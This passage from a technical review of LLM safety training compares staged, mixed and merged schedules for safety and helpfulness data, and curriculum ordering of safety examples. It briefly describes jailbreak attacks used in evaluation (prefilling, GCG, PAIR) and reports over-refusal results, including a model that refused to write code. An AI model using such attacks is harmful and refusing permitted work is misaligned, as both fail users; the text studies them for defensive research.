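(The paper gives the last average as 86.67%, but the two scores in that row average 87.84%.)

With ordinary pairs, the mixed model was only slightly worse than the safety-first model on both measures. The safety-last model was 19 points more harmless and 9 points less helpful than the mixed model. This trade-off doesn't show that either schedule is better. The staged averages also match those that Lin and colleagues reported for plain DPO, but the two teams overlap, so these may be the same runs and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

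The choice of answer pairs had a much larger effect than the schedule. RSDPO-W, another method in the comparison, also trained on mixed data but chose pairs whose answers differed greatly in reward. It scored 94.03% on harmlessness, 38 points above plain mixed DPO, and 70.06% on helpfulness, one point below. The researchers had selected the HelpSteer2 pairs in a similar way, which may explain why every model in that experiment was at least 97% harmless.

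### Prompts that ask for two things

The researchers argue that single-purpose prompts limit both schedules. If a prompt asks only for something dangerous, a safe answer can hardly be very helpful, so a model can't learn to be both safe and helpful from pairs built from that prompt.

Their evidence for this is weaker than the argument. When they sampled answers to safety prompts, over 30% got the lowest helpfulness score, and drawing 64 answers instead of 16 didn't improve the distribution of scores. But the judge was instructed to ignore safety when scoring helpfulness, so a plain refusal would score badly by design. Drawing more answers from the same model should also leave the distribution about the same, whatever the prompt.

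MORA builds prompts with both demands as follows:

1. Sample the model's answers to safety prompts, and keep the prompts whose answers average below 3.5 out of 5 for helpfulness.
2. Pair each one with a random harmless request, and have a language model write four messages that combine the two as an ordinary user might.
3. Have the model in training answer each message eight times. Llama Guard 3 labels the answers safe or unsafe, and a reward model scores them.
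4. Discard any message whose eight answers are all safe or all unsafe. Of the rest, keep the one with the widest gap in reward between its best safe answer and its worst unsafe answer.
5. Use those two answers as a DPO pair.

In one example, the user asks how to get a legally parked car towed, and then about the thinking errors that cognitive behavioural therapy covers. A good answer declines the first request and explains the second. The losing answer in a MORA pair is always unsafe, so training never directly penalises a flat refusal. Training favours partial help only because the highest-scoring safe answer will usually address the harmless request.

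The researchers replaced the pure safety data with 5,856 of these examples. This raised the average score by 22 points for safety-first training, 13 for safety-last and 24 for mixed. The differences between schedules were smaller. The mixed model was 5.9 points more helpful than the safety-first one but 2.7 points less harmless, whereas on HelpSteer2 mixing had done best on both measures.

The combined prompts account for only part of MORA's improvement. RSDPO-W averaged 82% on ordinary prompts, so the combined prompts may have added only about six points of the gain in mixed training. Llama Guard 3 both helped select MORA's training answers and graded the harmlessness test, which may have inflated the scores.

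A safety stage built from MORA's prompts is also partly mixed training, because it includes harmless requests with proper answers. In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model for helpfulness on UltraFeedback, then added up to 5,000 MORA examples to a safety stage of 10,000 ordinary ones. As they added more MORA examples, helpfulness rose steadily to about 73%, and harmlessness stayed above 97%. A developer who prefers separate stages can therefore get some of the benefit of mixing by including such examples in the safety stage.

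### One label for both objectives

Simply mixing helpfulness and safety data can undermine both goals. In *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2024) give an example of a model trained this way that refused to write a piece of code but answered a harmful request. They trained Mistral 7B with SFT on a mixture of helpfulness and safety data, then with DPO on 30,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, ranked by helpfulness, and 30,000 from PKU-SafeRLHF, ranked by safety.

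One example is weak evidence, but the model also did badly on larger tests. It gave harmless answers to only 39.7% of prompts designed to draw out harmful content.

In a simple mixture, each pair has a winner, but nothing in the loss records whether it won on safety or on helpfulness. Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization (BFPO) gives each pair a single number that combines the two. It ranks a helpful safe answer first, then an unhelpful safe one, then an unhelpful harmful one, and puts a detailed harmful answer last. If y_h is the more helpful of two answers and y_l the less helpful, the label is

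$$g=\tfrac32\,s_h-\tfrac12\,s_l-\alpha$$

where s_h and s_l are 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one, and α is a constant that the researchers set to 0.5.

| More helpful answer | Less helpful answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 1 |
| Safe | Safe | 0.5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −0.5 |
| Unsafe | Safe | −1 |

A positive label tells training to favour the more helpful answer, and a negative label tells it to favour the other. If both answers are unsafe, the less helpful one wins because it does less harm. The loss is

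$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BFPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(h(y_h)-h(y_l)-g/\tau\big)^2\Big]$$

Here h(y) is the same log-ratio as in DPO, and τ serves the same purpose as β. This loss sets a target for the gap between the answers and penalises overshooting it, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens. Zhang and colleagues prove that the loss has the same optimum as reinforcement learning on a reward that multiplies a safety term by a helpfulness term.

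The table gives results for Mistral 7B. Helpfulness is the AlpacaEval 2.0 score, and safety is the share of harmless answers on the generation tests. IPO is an earlier method that uses the same squared loss but sets a single positive target for every pair.

| Training | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness data only | 10.99 | 62.94% |
| DPO, safety data only | 4.34 | 96.91% |
| DPO, mixed | 14.71 | 39.71% |
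| IPO, mixed | 13.15 | 89.76% |
| BFPO, mixed | 13.33 | 95.24% |
| BFPO, α = 0 | 12.76 | 92.87% |
| BFPO, α = 0, random batches | 15.59 | 88.76% |

BFPO was far safer than mixed DPO and almost as helpful, but the combined label doesn't explain most of the difference in safety. IPO had no such label and still reached 89.76% on the same mixture, which suggests that plain DPO's loss was the main problem. With α at 0 and randomly mixed batches, BFPO was about as safe as IPO and 2.4 points more helpful, so the label may have mainly improved helpfulness.

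BFPO normally draws equal numbers of safety and helpfulness examples for each batch. In the last two rows, safety is four points higher with this balancing, and helpfulness is almost three points lower. Since each dataset had 30,000 pairs, random batches should already have been close to half and half, so differences this large may be partly chance.

The helpfulness-only model is Zephyr-7B-beta, a released assistant that started from the same base model as the others but had a different SFT stage with no added safety data. For the other models, only selected layers were trained during preference optimization. Because the models differ in more than safety data, comparing the first and third rows does not show that adding safety data made the model less safe.

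Zhang and colleagues tested a separate safety stage, but not on the same data as their mixed models. They trained Zephyr further on about 1,500 prompts that it had answered harmfully. Plain DPO raised safety from 62.94% to 74.39%, and BFPO raised it to 88.79%. Both also improved helpfulness. The short DPO stage at the end gave a much safer model than mixed DPO on 60,000 pairs. But the short stage targeted the model's own failures, and the classifier that had identified them also judged the test answers. The results therefore don't show whether the schedule or the better-targeted data made the difference.

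### Training separately and merging the weights

In model merging, a developer trains separate models for safety and helpfulness, then combines their weights. The two datasets can't interfere with each other during training, and the developer can change the balance between the objectives without more training. Merging works best when the models share a starting point, because their weights then correspond.

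SACPO has a merging variant called P-SACPO, which avoids having to search for the right price on safety, λ. Wachi and colleagues first trained a model for helpfulness, then gave it a deliberately strong safety stage with a coefficient of 0.01. They averaged the weights from before and after that stage:

$$\theta=q\,\theta_{\text{after}}+(1-q)\,\theta_{\text{before}}$$

They tried q values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The merged models struck different balances between helpfulness and safety, and did better than averages of a helpfulness model and a safety model trained separately. The results appear only on a plot, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

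The exact solutions behind SACPO suggest why this works better. Suppose a developer averaged the log-probabilities of the two models instead of their weights. Writing λ̄ for the deliberately high price on safety, the result would be

$$\pi_r^{\,1-q}\;\pi_{r+\bar\lambda g}^{\,q}\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r+q\bar\lambda g}{\beta}\Big)$$

In this formula, g is SACPO's safety score. Changing q changes only the weight on safety, so helpfulness keeps its full weight. With separately trained models, the exponent would contain (1 − q)r + qλ̄g, so raising the weight on safety would lower the weight on helpfulness. Averaging the models' parameters only approximates averaging their log-probabilities, and the approximation is better when the models are close together.

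### Merging against mixing

In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison. They started with two released assistants, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct, and ten preference datasets, which they sorted into five groups by what the ratings measured: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness with honesty, and helpfulness with harmlessness.

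For mixing, they ran DPO on data from all the groups together and tried three ways of choosing the mixture. The simplest was to set the proportions by hand. Another filtered the data with a reward model, and the third, Hummer, limited the amount of conflicting data. For merging, they trained one model per group and combined the five models using 12 existing methods and one of their own.

Most merging methods work on the change in each weight from the starting model. The simplest average or add these changes. Others first discard some of them, at random or by size. TSVM (task singular vector merging) breaks each layer's changes into their main directions, drops the minor ones and adjusts the rest to reduce overlap between models. RESM, the researchers' own method, builds on TSVM. It gives more influence to models with unusually large changes and keeps more directions in layers where most weights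 barely moved.

In the table, helpfulness is an average over eight tests of knowledge, maths, code and conversation, and honesty is the share of answers without hallucinations. SALAD-Bench measures the safety of answers. OR-Bench contains harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and a higher score means fewer refusals. The overall gain is the average of the percentage improvements in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, where harmlessness is the average of the SALAD-Bench and OR-Bench scores.

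| Model and method | Helpful | Honest | Safe answers | OR-Bench | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, before | 58.79 | 53.50 | 91.16 | 26.97 | – |
| Best mix (Hummer) | 60.35 | 55.60 | 92.10 | 50.11 | 10.16% |
| Weight average | 59.63 | 57.78 | 91.72 | 41.48 | 7.39% |
| TSVM | 59.30 | 56.20 | 89.43 | 67.76 | 13.00% |
| RESM | 59.62 | 58.20 | 89.92 | 69.27 | 14.97% |
| Mistral, before | 41.70 | 62.17 | 78.07 | 74.68 | – |
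| Best mix (Hummer) | 42.50 | 62.05 | 81.85 | 75.28 | 1.53% |
| Weight average | 42.35 | 60.60 | 81.51 | 72.90 | 0.04% |
| TSVM | 43.02 | 61.10 | 83.25 | 78.51 | 2.45% |
| RESM | 43.15 | 61.50 | 84.25 | 80.25 | 3.36% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that merging is a good alternative to mixing. On each model, nine of the 12 existing merging methods beat the hand-set mixture on overall gain, but only three beat Hummer. The choice of merging method therefore mattered a lot. On both models, simply averaging the weights did worse than the best mix.

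On Llama, RESM gave slightly fewer safe answers than the starting model and 2.2 points fewer than Hummer, so the results don't show that merging made the model safer. Its harmlessness score rose because it refused far fewer harmless prompts, which the original Llama had refused very often. Harmlessness contributed 11.6 of the 15 points in RESM's overall gain. The Mistral results are stronger, since RESM beat the best mix on safe answers, OR-Bench and helpfulness, and was only slightly worse on honesty.

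The comparison also favours merging in some ways, although both approaches drew on the same collection of datasets. The researchers tried 13 merging methods and only three kinds of mixture, so merging had more chances to produce a high score. They trained the single-group models with combinations of four values of β and two learning rates and kept the best, but for the hand-set mixture they describe only a search over three data proportions. Reward-model filtering and Hummer also removed examples from the mixed data that the single-group models could still use.

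### Merging against staging

Yang and colleagues also compared merging with staged DPO on three of their five groups. They trained first on helpfulness and honesty, then on helpfulness and harmlessness, and finally on helpfulness alone. The staged Llama model gained 12.21% overall, compared with 14.56% for RESM, and half of the 12 existing merging methods also beat it. The staged Mistral model gained 0.35%, compared with 2.83% for RESM, and only one existing method beat it. The staged Llama model gave more safe answers than RESM (90.63% against 89.26%), but RESM refused fewer harmless prompts.

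These figures also allow a rough comparison of staging and mixing. Staged training did better than the best mix on Llama (12.21% to 10.16%) but worse on Mistral (0.35% to 1.53%). The staged runs used less of the data, so neither result shows the effect of the schedule alone.

The MORA paper also compared merging with staged DPO, adding truthfulness as a third objective. In all four combinations of model and dataset, merging by task singular vectors gave a safer but less helpful model than staged DPO. The trade-off was sometimes very favourable. On Mistral with UltraFeedback, harmlessness rose from 27.11% to 71.26%, while helpfulness fell only from 72.91% to 70.63%. Merging by plain averaging did much worse. On Llama with the same data, it raised harmlessness by 3.5 points and lowered helpfulness by 11.

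Merging doesn't reliably repair forgetting. Harmon and colleagues averaged the weights of three post-trained models with those of their earlier versions. Adding even a small share of the earlier weights made Qwen2.5-Coder-7B perform worse and OpenThinker3-7B much worse. The third model, OpenThinker-7B, improved slightly overall but still showed moderate forgetting.

They suggest two reasons. They merged only two models at a time, whereas earlier studies often merged eight or more, and their models may have moved unusually far apart during training. The second reason seems more likely to matter, because P-SACPO also merged only two models and worked well. Its models were separated by a single short DPO stage, while Qwen2.5-Coder had undergone extensive further training on code. These tests measured knowledge, so they don't show whether merging can restore lost refusals, but they suggest that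 a developer shouldn't rely on merging to repair the damage from a long later training stage.

### An experiment that would isolate the schedule

Using the same β for every schedule isn't enough to make a DPO comparison fair. Suppose half of the pairs rank two answers by helpfulness, and the other half rank the same two by safety. Let Δr and Δg be the differences between the answers' helpfulness and safety scores. If the differences are small, mixed DPO at its exact optimum moves the log-odds between the answers by

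$$\frac{\Delta r+\Delta g}{2\beta}$$

because it fits an average of the two preferences. Staged DPO moves them by Δr/β in one stage and Δg/β in the other, so it moves them twice as far in total. The staged model has effectively had stronger training, even though both runs used the same pairs and the same β.

A researcher could remove this difference by splitting the mixed run in two as well. Every run would have two halves of equal length, with a new reference model and a fresh learning-rate schedule at the midpoint:

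| Run | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-last | Helpfulness pairs | Safety pairs |
| Safety-first | Safety pairs | Helpfulness pairs |
| Mixed | Half of each | The other half of each |

In this simplified case, the mixed run moves the log-odds by (Δr + Δg)/2β in each half, so all three runs have the same exact optimum. They also use the same pairs and number of updates, and differ only in which pairs appear in which half, so any consistent gap between the finished models would come from the schedule. Comparing the mixed run with an ordinary one that has no midpoint reset would show how much the reset contributes.

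Each schedule would still need several runs to trace its whole trade-off curve. With five amounts of safety data, three values of β and three random seeds, the three schedules would require 135 runs. At SACPO's pace of about two hours for both stages on eight GPUs, that would take around 11 days for a 7-billion-parameter model. Merging would add almost no compute, because the first stages of the two staged runs already produce a helpfulness model and a safety model.

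The tests should include disguised harmful requests, since AdvBench scores were too close to 100% to distinguish the schedules, and harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The judge should be a different model from any classifier used to build the training data. The researcher would choose settings on one set of prompts and report results on another, then compare the schedules' helpfulness at the same level of safety. Repeating the experiment with MORA's combined prompts would show whether the schedule still matters when each example already trains the model on both objectives.

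## Ordering safety examples from easy to hard

Developers usually shuffle the examples within a safety stage. In curriculum learning, they instead sort them, typically from easy to hard, on the theory that a model learns difficult distinctions better after it has learned simple ones. This choice is separate from whether safety training comes before or after helpfulness training.

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, tested the idea with a schedule called Staged-Competence. Averaged over three models, it cut harmful responses to unfamiliar prompts from 23.5% with ordinary DPO to 9.9%, and the success rate of five jailbreak attacks from 37.4% to 20.9%. The schedule changes more than the order of the examples, so ordering alone may not explain these large gains.

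### How to score a pair's difficulty

The preference pairs came from PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF. Kumar and colleagues kept only the pairs in which GPT-4o-mini judged the preferred answer safe and the rejected one unsafe, which left 10,931 of 92,840. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the preferred answers were unsafe, because annotators marked the safer of two answers as preferred even when both were harmful. In HH-RLHF, 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe. In one pair, for example, the user asked for a senator's home address and the rejected answer was a refusal.

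The difficulty of each pair of safe and unsafe answers depends on the model. Before any training, the model writes its own answer to each prompt. A small sentence encoder then turns all three answers into vectors. The margin is the similarity of the model's answer to the safe answer minus its similarity to the unsafe one. If those similarities are 0.7 and 0.4, the margin is 0.3 and the pair is fairly easy. If they are reversed, the margin is −0.3 and the pair is hard, because the model has to move away from what it would naturally write.

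This measure takes little compute, but it is crude. The encoder reads only the first 256 tokens and compares general meaning, so it may miss a small difference that makes an answer dangerous. The researchers didn't test whether a stronger encoder would produce a better ordering.

### One training run, from start to finish

Staged-Competence divides the pairs into three buckets by difficulty and runs a DPO stage on each, starting with the easiest. The model from each stage becomes the reference model for the next. The researchers chose three stages after trying one, three, five and seven on a validation set.

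Within a stage, harder pairs become available gradually. A quantity called competence, borrowed from research on machine translation, sets the share of the bucket that the sampler can use. The standard square-root version is

$$c(t)=\min\!\left(1,\;\sqrt{c_0^2+(1-c_0^2)\,\frac{t}{T}}\right)$$

where t counts the updates so far, T is the number of updates needed to release the whole bucket, and the starting value c₀ is 0.01.

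The Llama-3-8B run used 7,371 training pairs in batches of 32, with five passes per stage. That gives about 2,457 pairs per bucket and 384 updates per stage. The table assumes that each bucket becomes fully available only at the end of its stage.

| Update | Pairs available | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Easiest 1% of the easy bucket, about 25 pairs | Starting model |
| 96 | Easiest half of the easy bucket | Starting model |
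| 384 | Easiest 1% of the middle bucket | Model after stage 1 |
| 576 | Easiest 71% of the middle bucket | Model after stage 1 |
| 768 | Easiest 1% of the hard bucket | Model after stage 2 |
| 1,152 | The whole hard bucket | Model after stage 2 |

Training starts with prompts where the model's original answer resembled the safe one and ends with prompts where that answer was closer to the harmful one.

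The schedule also changes how often each pair is used in training. If the sampler draws evenly from the available pairs, it draws each one about 10(1 − p) times, where p is the pair's position in its bucket, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. The easiest pairs would appear about ten times each and the hardest hardly at all, whereas shuffled DPO uses every pair five times.

### Results and costs

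Kumar and colleagues started from versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B from which other developers had removed the trained refusals. These models answered between 73% and 94% of the harmful test prompts. For every method, the researchers trained small LoRA adapters with the same learning rate and β. The main results are averages over three training runs with different random seeds.

The test prompts came from AdvBench, SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI, and differed considerably from the training prompts. For example, malware and cyberattacks made up 2.1% of training prompts but 11.8% of test prompts. The harmful-response rate on those test prompts fell from 24.2% with ordinary DPO to 3.8% with the curriculum. The researchers emphasise that the gain was largest in categories with little training data, where the rate fell from 29.7% to 7.5%, compared with 16.5% to 4.4% elsewhere. But the rate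 fell by about three-quarters in both groups, so the curriculum helped about equally with familiar and unfamiliar kinds of harm.

Staged-Competence made its largest improvement against an attack on Qwen3-8B, where it cut the success rate of prefilling from 60.0% to 23.5%. In prefilling, the attacker forces the model to begin with the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer. Staged-Competence also lowered the probability of harmful tokens well beyond the opening words, which may explain why the model could recover after starting a harmful answer. On Llama, the improvement against PAIR, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the prompt, was within one standard deviation.

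General ability fell slightly but fairly consistently. HellaSwag, in the table below, tests common-sense sentence completion. Each cell shows the score after ordinary DPO, then the score after Staged-Competence.

| Test | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Yi-1.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 59.9% / 57.9% | 71.0% / 70.1% | 62.9% / 59.9% |
| HellaSwag accuracy | 59.7% / 56.5% | 79.1% / 80.0% | 70.1% / 70.3% |
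| XSTest over-refusal | 0.1% / 0.3% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 1.6% / 1.1% |

MMLU scores fell by 0.9 to 3.0 points, and over-refusal stayed near zero. The researchers didn't measure win rates, so these results don't show whether ordinary answers became less helpful.

The benefit is likely to be much smaller for a model that already refuses most harmful requests. When the team repeated the experiment on the original releases of the three models, with their safety training intact, harmful-response rates after ordinary DPO were between 0% and 6.7%. The biggest improvement over ordinary DPO was from 6.7% to 3.8%, in a single run.

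The size of the gain is also uncertain, particularly for Qwen. In a separate single-seed experiment with slightly more training data, Staged-Competence reduced Qwen's average harmful-response rate to 4.0%, compared with 13.3% in the main experiment. With half the data, Qwen's rate was 46.0%, worse than the 32.9% from ordinary DPO with all the data. Llama, however, did better with half the data than with ordinary DPO on all of it. On a noisier set of 45,175 pairs, the curriculum cut Qwen's rate from 58.5% to 23.2%, but Llama's only from 72.2% to 65.6%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* originally reported gains of 16% and 20% in its abstract, but the revised version lowered them to 13.6 and 16.5 percentage points.

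### What the ablations can separate

Kumar and colleagues compared ordinary DPO with three partial versions of their method. Sequential trains on the pairs in a fixed order from easy to hard. Sqrt-Competence samples by competence in a single stage. Curri-DPO, an earlier method, uses the three buckets and updates the reference model but shuffles the pairs within each bucket. The rates below are averages over the three models. GCG is an attack that adds an optimised string of tokens to the prompt.

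| Method | Updates reference model | Harmful responses | Prefilling success | GCG success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, shuffled | No | 23.5% | 45.3% | 23.9% |
| Sequential | No | 19.3% | 40.8% | 18.9% |
| Sqrt-Competence | No | 13.9% | 33.2% | 14.6% |
| Curri-DPO | Yes | 19.1% | 34.9% | 19.4% |
| Staged-Competence | Yes | 9.9% | 22.6% | 8.8% |

Sequential comes closest to isolating the effect of order, because it changes neither the reference model nor how often each pair appears. It lowered the rate of harmful responses by about four points, less than a third of the full gain. The improvement exceeded the variation between seeds on every benchmark for Llama and Yi, but on none for Qwen.

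Even this result doesn't show that easy-to-hard is the right order. Sorting puts pairs of similar difficulty in the same batch, which might help in either order. The researchers didn't test this with a hard-first run.

The benefit of staging is harder to interpret. Curri-DPO beat ordinary DPO by 4.5 points, but it both sorts the buckets by difficulty and updates the reference model between them. Each update lets the model drift further, so some of the gain could come from stronger training. Two results from Staged-Competence fit that explanation: its margin between safe and unsafe answers was about 2.5 times that of ordinary DPO, and it lowered MMLU scores. Testing a staged run with randomly filled buckets and ordinary DPO with a smaller β would help separate the effect of sorting from that of stronger training.

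Competence sampling had the largest average effect, lowering harmful responses by 9.6 points in a single stage and by 9.1 points when added to Curri-DPO. Much of this reduction came from Qwen. On Llama and Yi, Sqrt-Competence and Curri-DPO did about equally well.

Competence sampling also repeats easy pairs more often. In a single stage with even sampling, the model would see each pair from the hardest third fewer than two times on average, instead of five. Avoiding hard pairs can't explain the whole gain, because Staged-Competence trains as long on the hardest third as on the easiest and still does best. But repetition could explain some of it, and no ablation keeps the competence schedule while equalising how often each pair appears.

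### Choosing examples by difficulty

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) included a control that the safety experiment lacked. They trained four SFT models by DPO on two general preference datasets, with the pairs either shuffled or sorted from easy to hard. In other runs, they kept only the easiest 50% or 60% of pairs and shuffled them. A pair counted as hard if models trained on other pairs had a high DPO loss on it.

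Sorted and shuffled easy pairs performed similarly, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard pairs. Including the hard pairs lowered win rates by 9.4% overall. It didn't help to flip the labels of the hardest 40%, mix randomly chosen pairs into each sorted batch, or change the learning rate. Larger models could use more of the hard data. The best share of the data to train on was 64% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 81% for the 14-billion-parameter version.

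These experiments measured general answer quality, not safety, but they suggest comparing Staged-Competence with ordinary DPO on a shuffled set of the easier safety pairs. Kumar and colleagues trained on reduced datasets, but they removed pairs at random from every bucket.

Researchers also disagree about which pairs to keep. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends keeping the hard ones, where a DPO-trained model shows only a small preference for the winning answer. Gao and colleagues rank pairs in nearly the same way, using a difficulty score that rises as that preference shrinks, but they keep the easy ones.

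For safety, the closest experiment to hard-first training is in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026). They had two Llama 3 assistants answer 5,000 jailbreak prompts 64 times each, and scored each prompt's difficulty by the share of answers that at least two of three safety classifiers labeled harmful. For each model, they kept the prompts that had produced both safe and harmful answers, about 2,400 in total, and used one of the model's own safe answers as the SFT target.

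The researchers trained on these prompts from hardest to easiest in one run and in random order in another. In the mixed runs, they alternated these prompts with harmless ones written like jailbreaks. Each cell gives the attack success rate on WildJailbreak, then the refusal rate on its harmless jailbreak-style prompts.

| Training | 8B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% / 22.4% | 20.1% / 14.3% |
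| Hardest first | 2.1% / 83.8% | 1.1% / 90.0% |
| Random order | 3.1% / 78.6% | 0.9% / 91.4% |
| Hardest first, mixed | 5.1% / 49.0% | 3.4% / 66.2% |
| Random order, mixed | 7.9% / 30.0% | 6.8% / 52.4% |

When training included no harmless prompts, the order of the safety examples made little difference to safety. In the mixed runs, models trained on the hardest examples first scored about three points higher on safety but refused 14 to 19 points more of the harmless prompts, so this order was not clearly better.

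The researchers report these results only for the halfway point, when the hardest-first model had seen the hardest half of the prompts and the other model had seen a random half. The comparison therefore tests which examples to use more than their order. Results from the end of the runs, after both models had seen every prompt, would have isolated the effect of order. The researchers stopped at the halfway point because most of the remaining prompts had drawn harmful answers no more than 5% of the time.

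The high refusal rates are also a reason to be cautious about the near-zero over-refusal rate in the Staged-Competence results. Kumar and colleagues tested over-refusal only on XSTest, whose short, direct questions look nothing like jailbreak prompts.

### Hard-first controls and null results in reasoning

Outside safety, researchers have compared orders more directly, with mixed results. *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) compared easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy orders on maths problems, using the same SFT data and training budget. Which worked better depended on the model, the task and the measure of difficulty. *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* (2026) compared a curriculum, a mixed schedule and random order. The curriculum did best on Sudoku (20.5%, against 19.0% for mixed and 16.4% for random), the mixed schedule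 on synthetic maths problems, and random order on code.

*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal et al., 2026) ran the broadest set of controls and found no consistent benefit from any curriculum. The study trained models with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters on synthetic arithmetic and logic problems, using both SFT and reinforcement learning. Easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and mixed-difficulty schedules used the same number of updates as random sampling. On one set of arithmetic problems, reinforcement learning raised Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy on the hardest questions from 3% to 27% with random sampling and to 28% with an easy-to-hard curriculum. Response lengths also hardly differed between schedules.

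The researchers chose these tasks because solving a hard problem means combining the steps of easier ones, so a curriculum had a good chance of helping. Refusing a disguised request for malware doesn't obviously build on refusing a blunt one in the same way, which weakens the theoretical case for ordering safety training from easy to hard. However, Mordig and colleagues tested neither refusals nor DPO, and their result doesn't rule out the modest gain from Sequential.

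## How whole training pipelines schedule safety

Most of the controlled experiments trained small models on one or two objectives for a few hours. Companies train much larger models through half a dozen stages or more, and they usually describe their schedule without comparing it with another. Developers who disclosed in recent technical reports where they put the safety data mostly mixed it into SFT and into reinforcement learning on human preferences, much as Meta did with Llama 2. Long stages on maths, code and tool use often follow, so the practical question for these pipelines is whether the model still refuses harmful requests after all the later training.

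### Reinforcement learning one domain at a time

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA trained Qwen3 base models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. After SFT, they ran reinforcement learning in five stages: RLHF, precise instruction following, maths, competitive programming and software engineering. The SFT data included safety examples, and the RLHF prompts covered harmlessness as well as helpfulness. The later stages rewarded other things, such as solving a maths problem or writing code that passed its tests.

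Much of the reason for separating the domains was engineering. Checking a maths answer takes a moment, but testing one batch of programs took almost 20 minutes before the team sped it up. In a mixed batch, training on the maths answers would have to wait for the program tests. Separate stages also allow different settings for each domain. In the maths stage, the team gave a reward of −1 for switching languages mid-reasoning, but the same penalty made the model worse at coding.

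Wang and colleagues give four reasons why later stages should do little damage:

1. The model trains on its own answers, so it keeps practising old behaviours that still earn a reward.
2. Reinforcement learning raises the average reward without forcing the model to copy exact text, so useful old knowledge can stay.
3. The rewards mostly agree across domains. Less rambling, for instance, helps everywhere.
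4. The prompts overlap little, and training moves from general skills to specialised ones.

The first reason agrees with the small-scale finding that on-policy training causes less forgetting than ordinary SFT. But it applies better to general answer quality than to refusals, because a model solving maths problems has no need to refuse and so is neither trained to refuse nor rewarded for it. The team also removed the KL penalty from every stage, so refusals survive only if updates on maths and code happen not to change the model's answers to dangerous prompts. Keeping the prompts distinct makes that more likely, but it also means that later training would not correct a loss of safety.

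The table gives the 8-billion-parameter model's scores after each stage. ArenaHard measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers, IFEval checks whether the model follows explicit instructions such as word limits, AIME is a maths competition, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| After | ArenaHard | IFEval | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.0 | 70.8 | 72.8 | 56.7 |
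| RLHF | 90.1 | 50.1 | 75.0 | 67.2 |
| Instruction following | 88.0 | 90.4 | 75.2 | 66.7 |
| Maths | 87.0 | 92.1 | 81.9 | 67.4 |
| Programming | 87.8 | 90.7 | 80.5 | 71.5 |
| Software engineering | 87.9 | 90.2 | 80.1 | 71.1 |

None of the last three stages lowered any of these scores by more than 1.4 points, which supports the team's argument as far as capabilities go. RLHF, however, cut the IFEval score by almost 21 points. The researchers attribute this drop to prompts that resembled IFEval's and a reward model whose preferences conflicted with strict instructions, which means their third and fourth reasons did not hold for this pair of objectives.

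The conflict also ran the other way. In early experiments, a simple rule-based reward for following instructions made the model's answers worse in other respects, because a badly written summary earned the full reward if it stayed under the word limit. A harmful answer within the limit would have earned it too. For the 8-billion-parameter model, which can answer with or without a chain of thought, the team avoided most of the damage by training instruction following only with the chain of thought turned off. For models that always reason first, it changed the reward so that an answer that broke an instruction scored 0, and any other answer scored 1 plus up to 1 more from the RLHF reward model. So although its pipeline was staged, the team trained two objectives jointly where they conflicted most.

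Wang and colleagues tried other orders. Putting instruction following before RLHF gave "much worse" results, though they publish no figures. They also initially trained on maths and code before RLHF, then found that starting with RLHF gave the maths stage a stronger model and shortened that stage considerably. These comparisons of order in a full pipeline concern capabilities, and the main results include no safety benchmark.

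### A different order for the next model

Three months later, the same group reversed part of this order. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) put instruction following first and RLHF later when training a model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at a time. They write that the best order is "not a universal constant" and depends on how the model behaves.

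The new RLHF stage, which used a reward model that reasons about two answers before scoring them, barely affected instruction following. Instruction-following training still lowered human-preference scores, so it makes sense that the team reversed the order, running it first and letting RLHF repair the loss. Both pipelines fit the rule that the more damaging stage should go first if the other can repair the damage without undoing the first stage's gains. In the small-scale experiments, safety training usually reduced helpfulness more than helpfulness training reduced safety. By this rule safety would go first, but only if helpfulness training could restore the lost helpfulness and leave the refusals intact. In Plaut's experiments with tool-using agents, the refusals mostly survived but the helpfulness didn't come back.

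Yang and colleagues also mixed domains when they found no conflict. One stage combined multiple-choice science questions (55%), tool use (30%) and structured output (15%), whose answers were similar in length and took similar times to check. The team gave training on long documents its own stage because adding other domains to it lowered unrelated scores. They decided for each group of tasks whether to stage or mix the training.

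Only 4,000 of the roughly 26 million SFT examples, or about 0.015%, were safety examples. Bianchi and colleagues needed about 3% in the small-scale experiments, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because 4,000 examples is a lot in absolute terms and the general chat data may also contain refusals. It isn't known whether the number of safety examples or their share matters more at this scale. The RLHF data also included synthetic safety prompts, but that stage lasted only about 30 updates and came before stages on long documents, programming and software engineering. As with the first model, the main results don't include a safety benchmark.

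### Repairing losses by distillation

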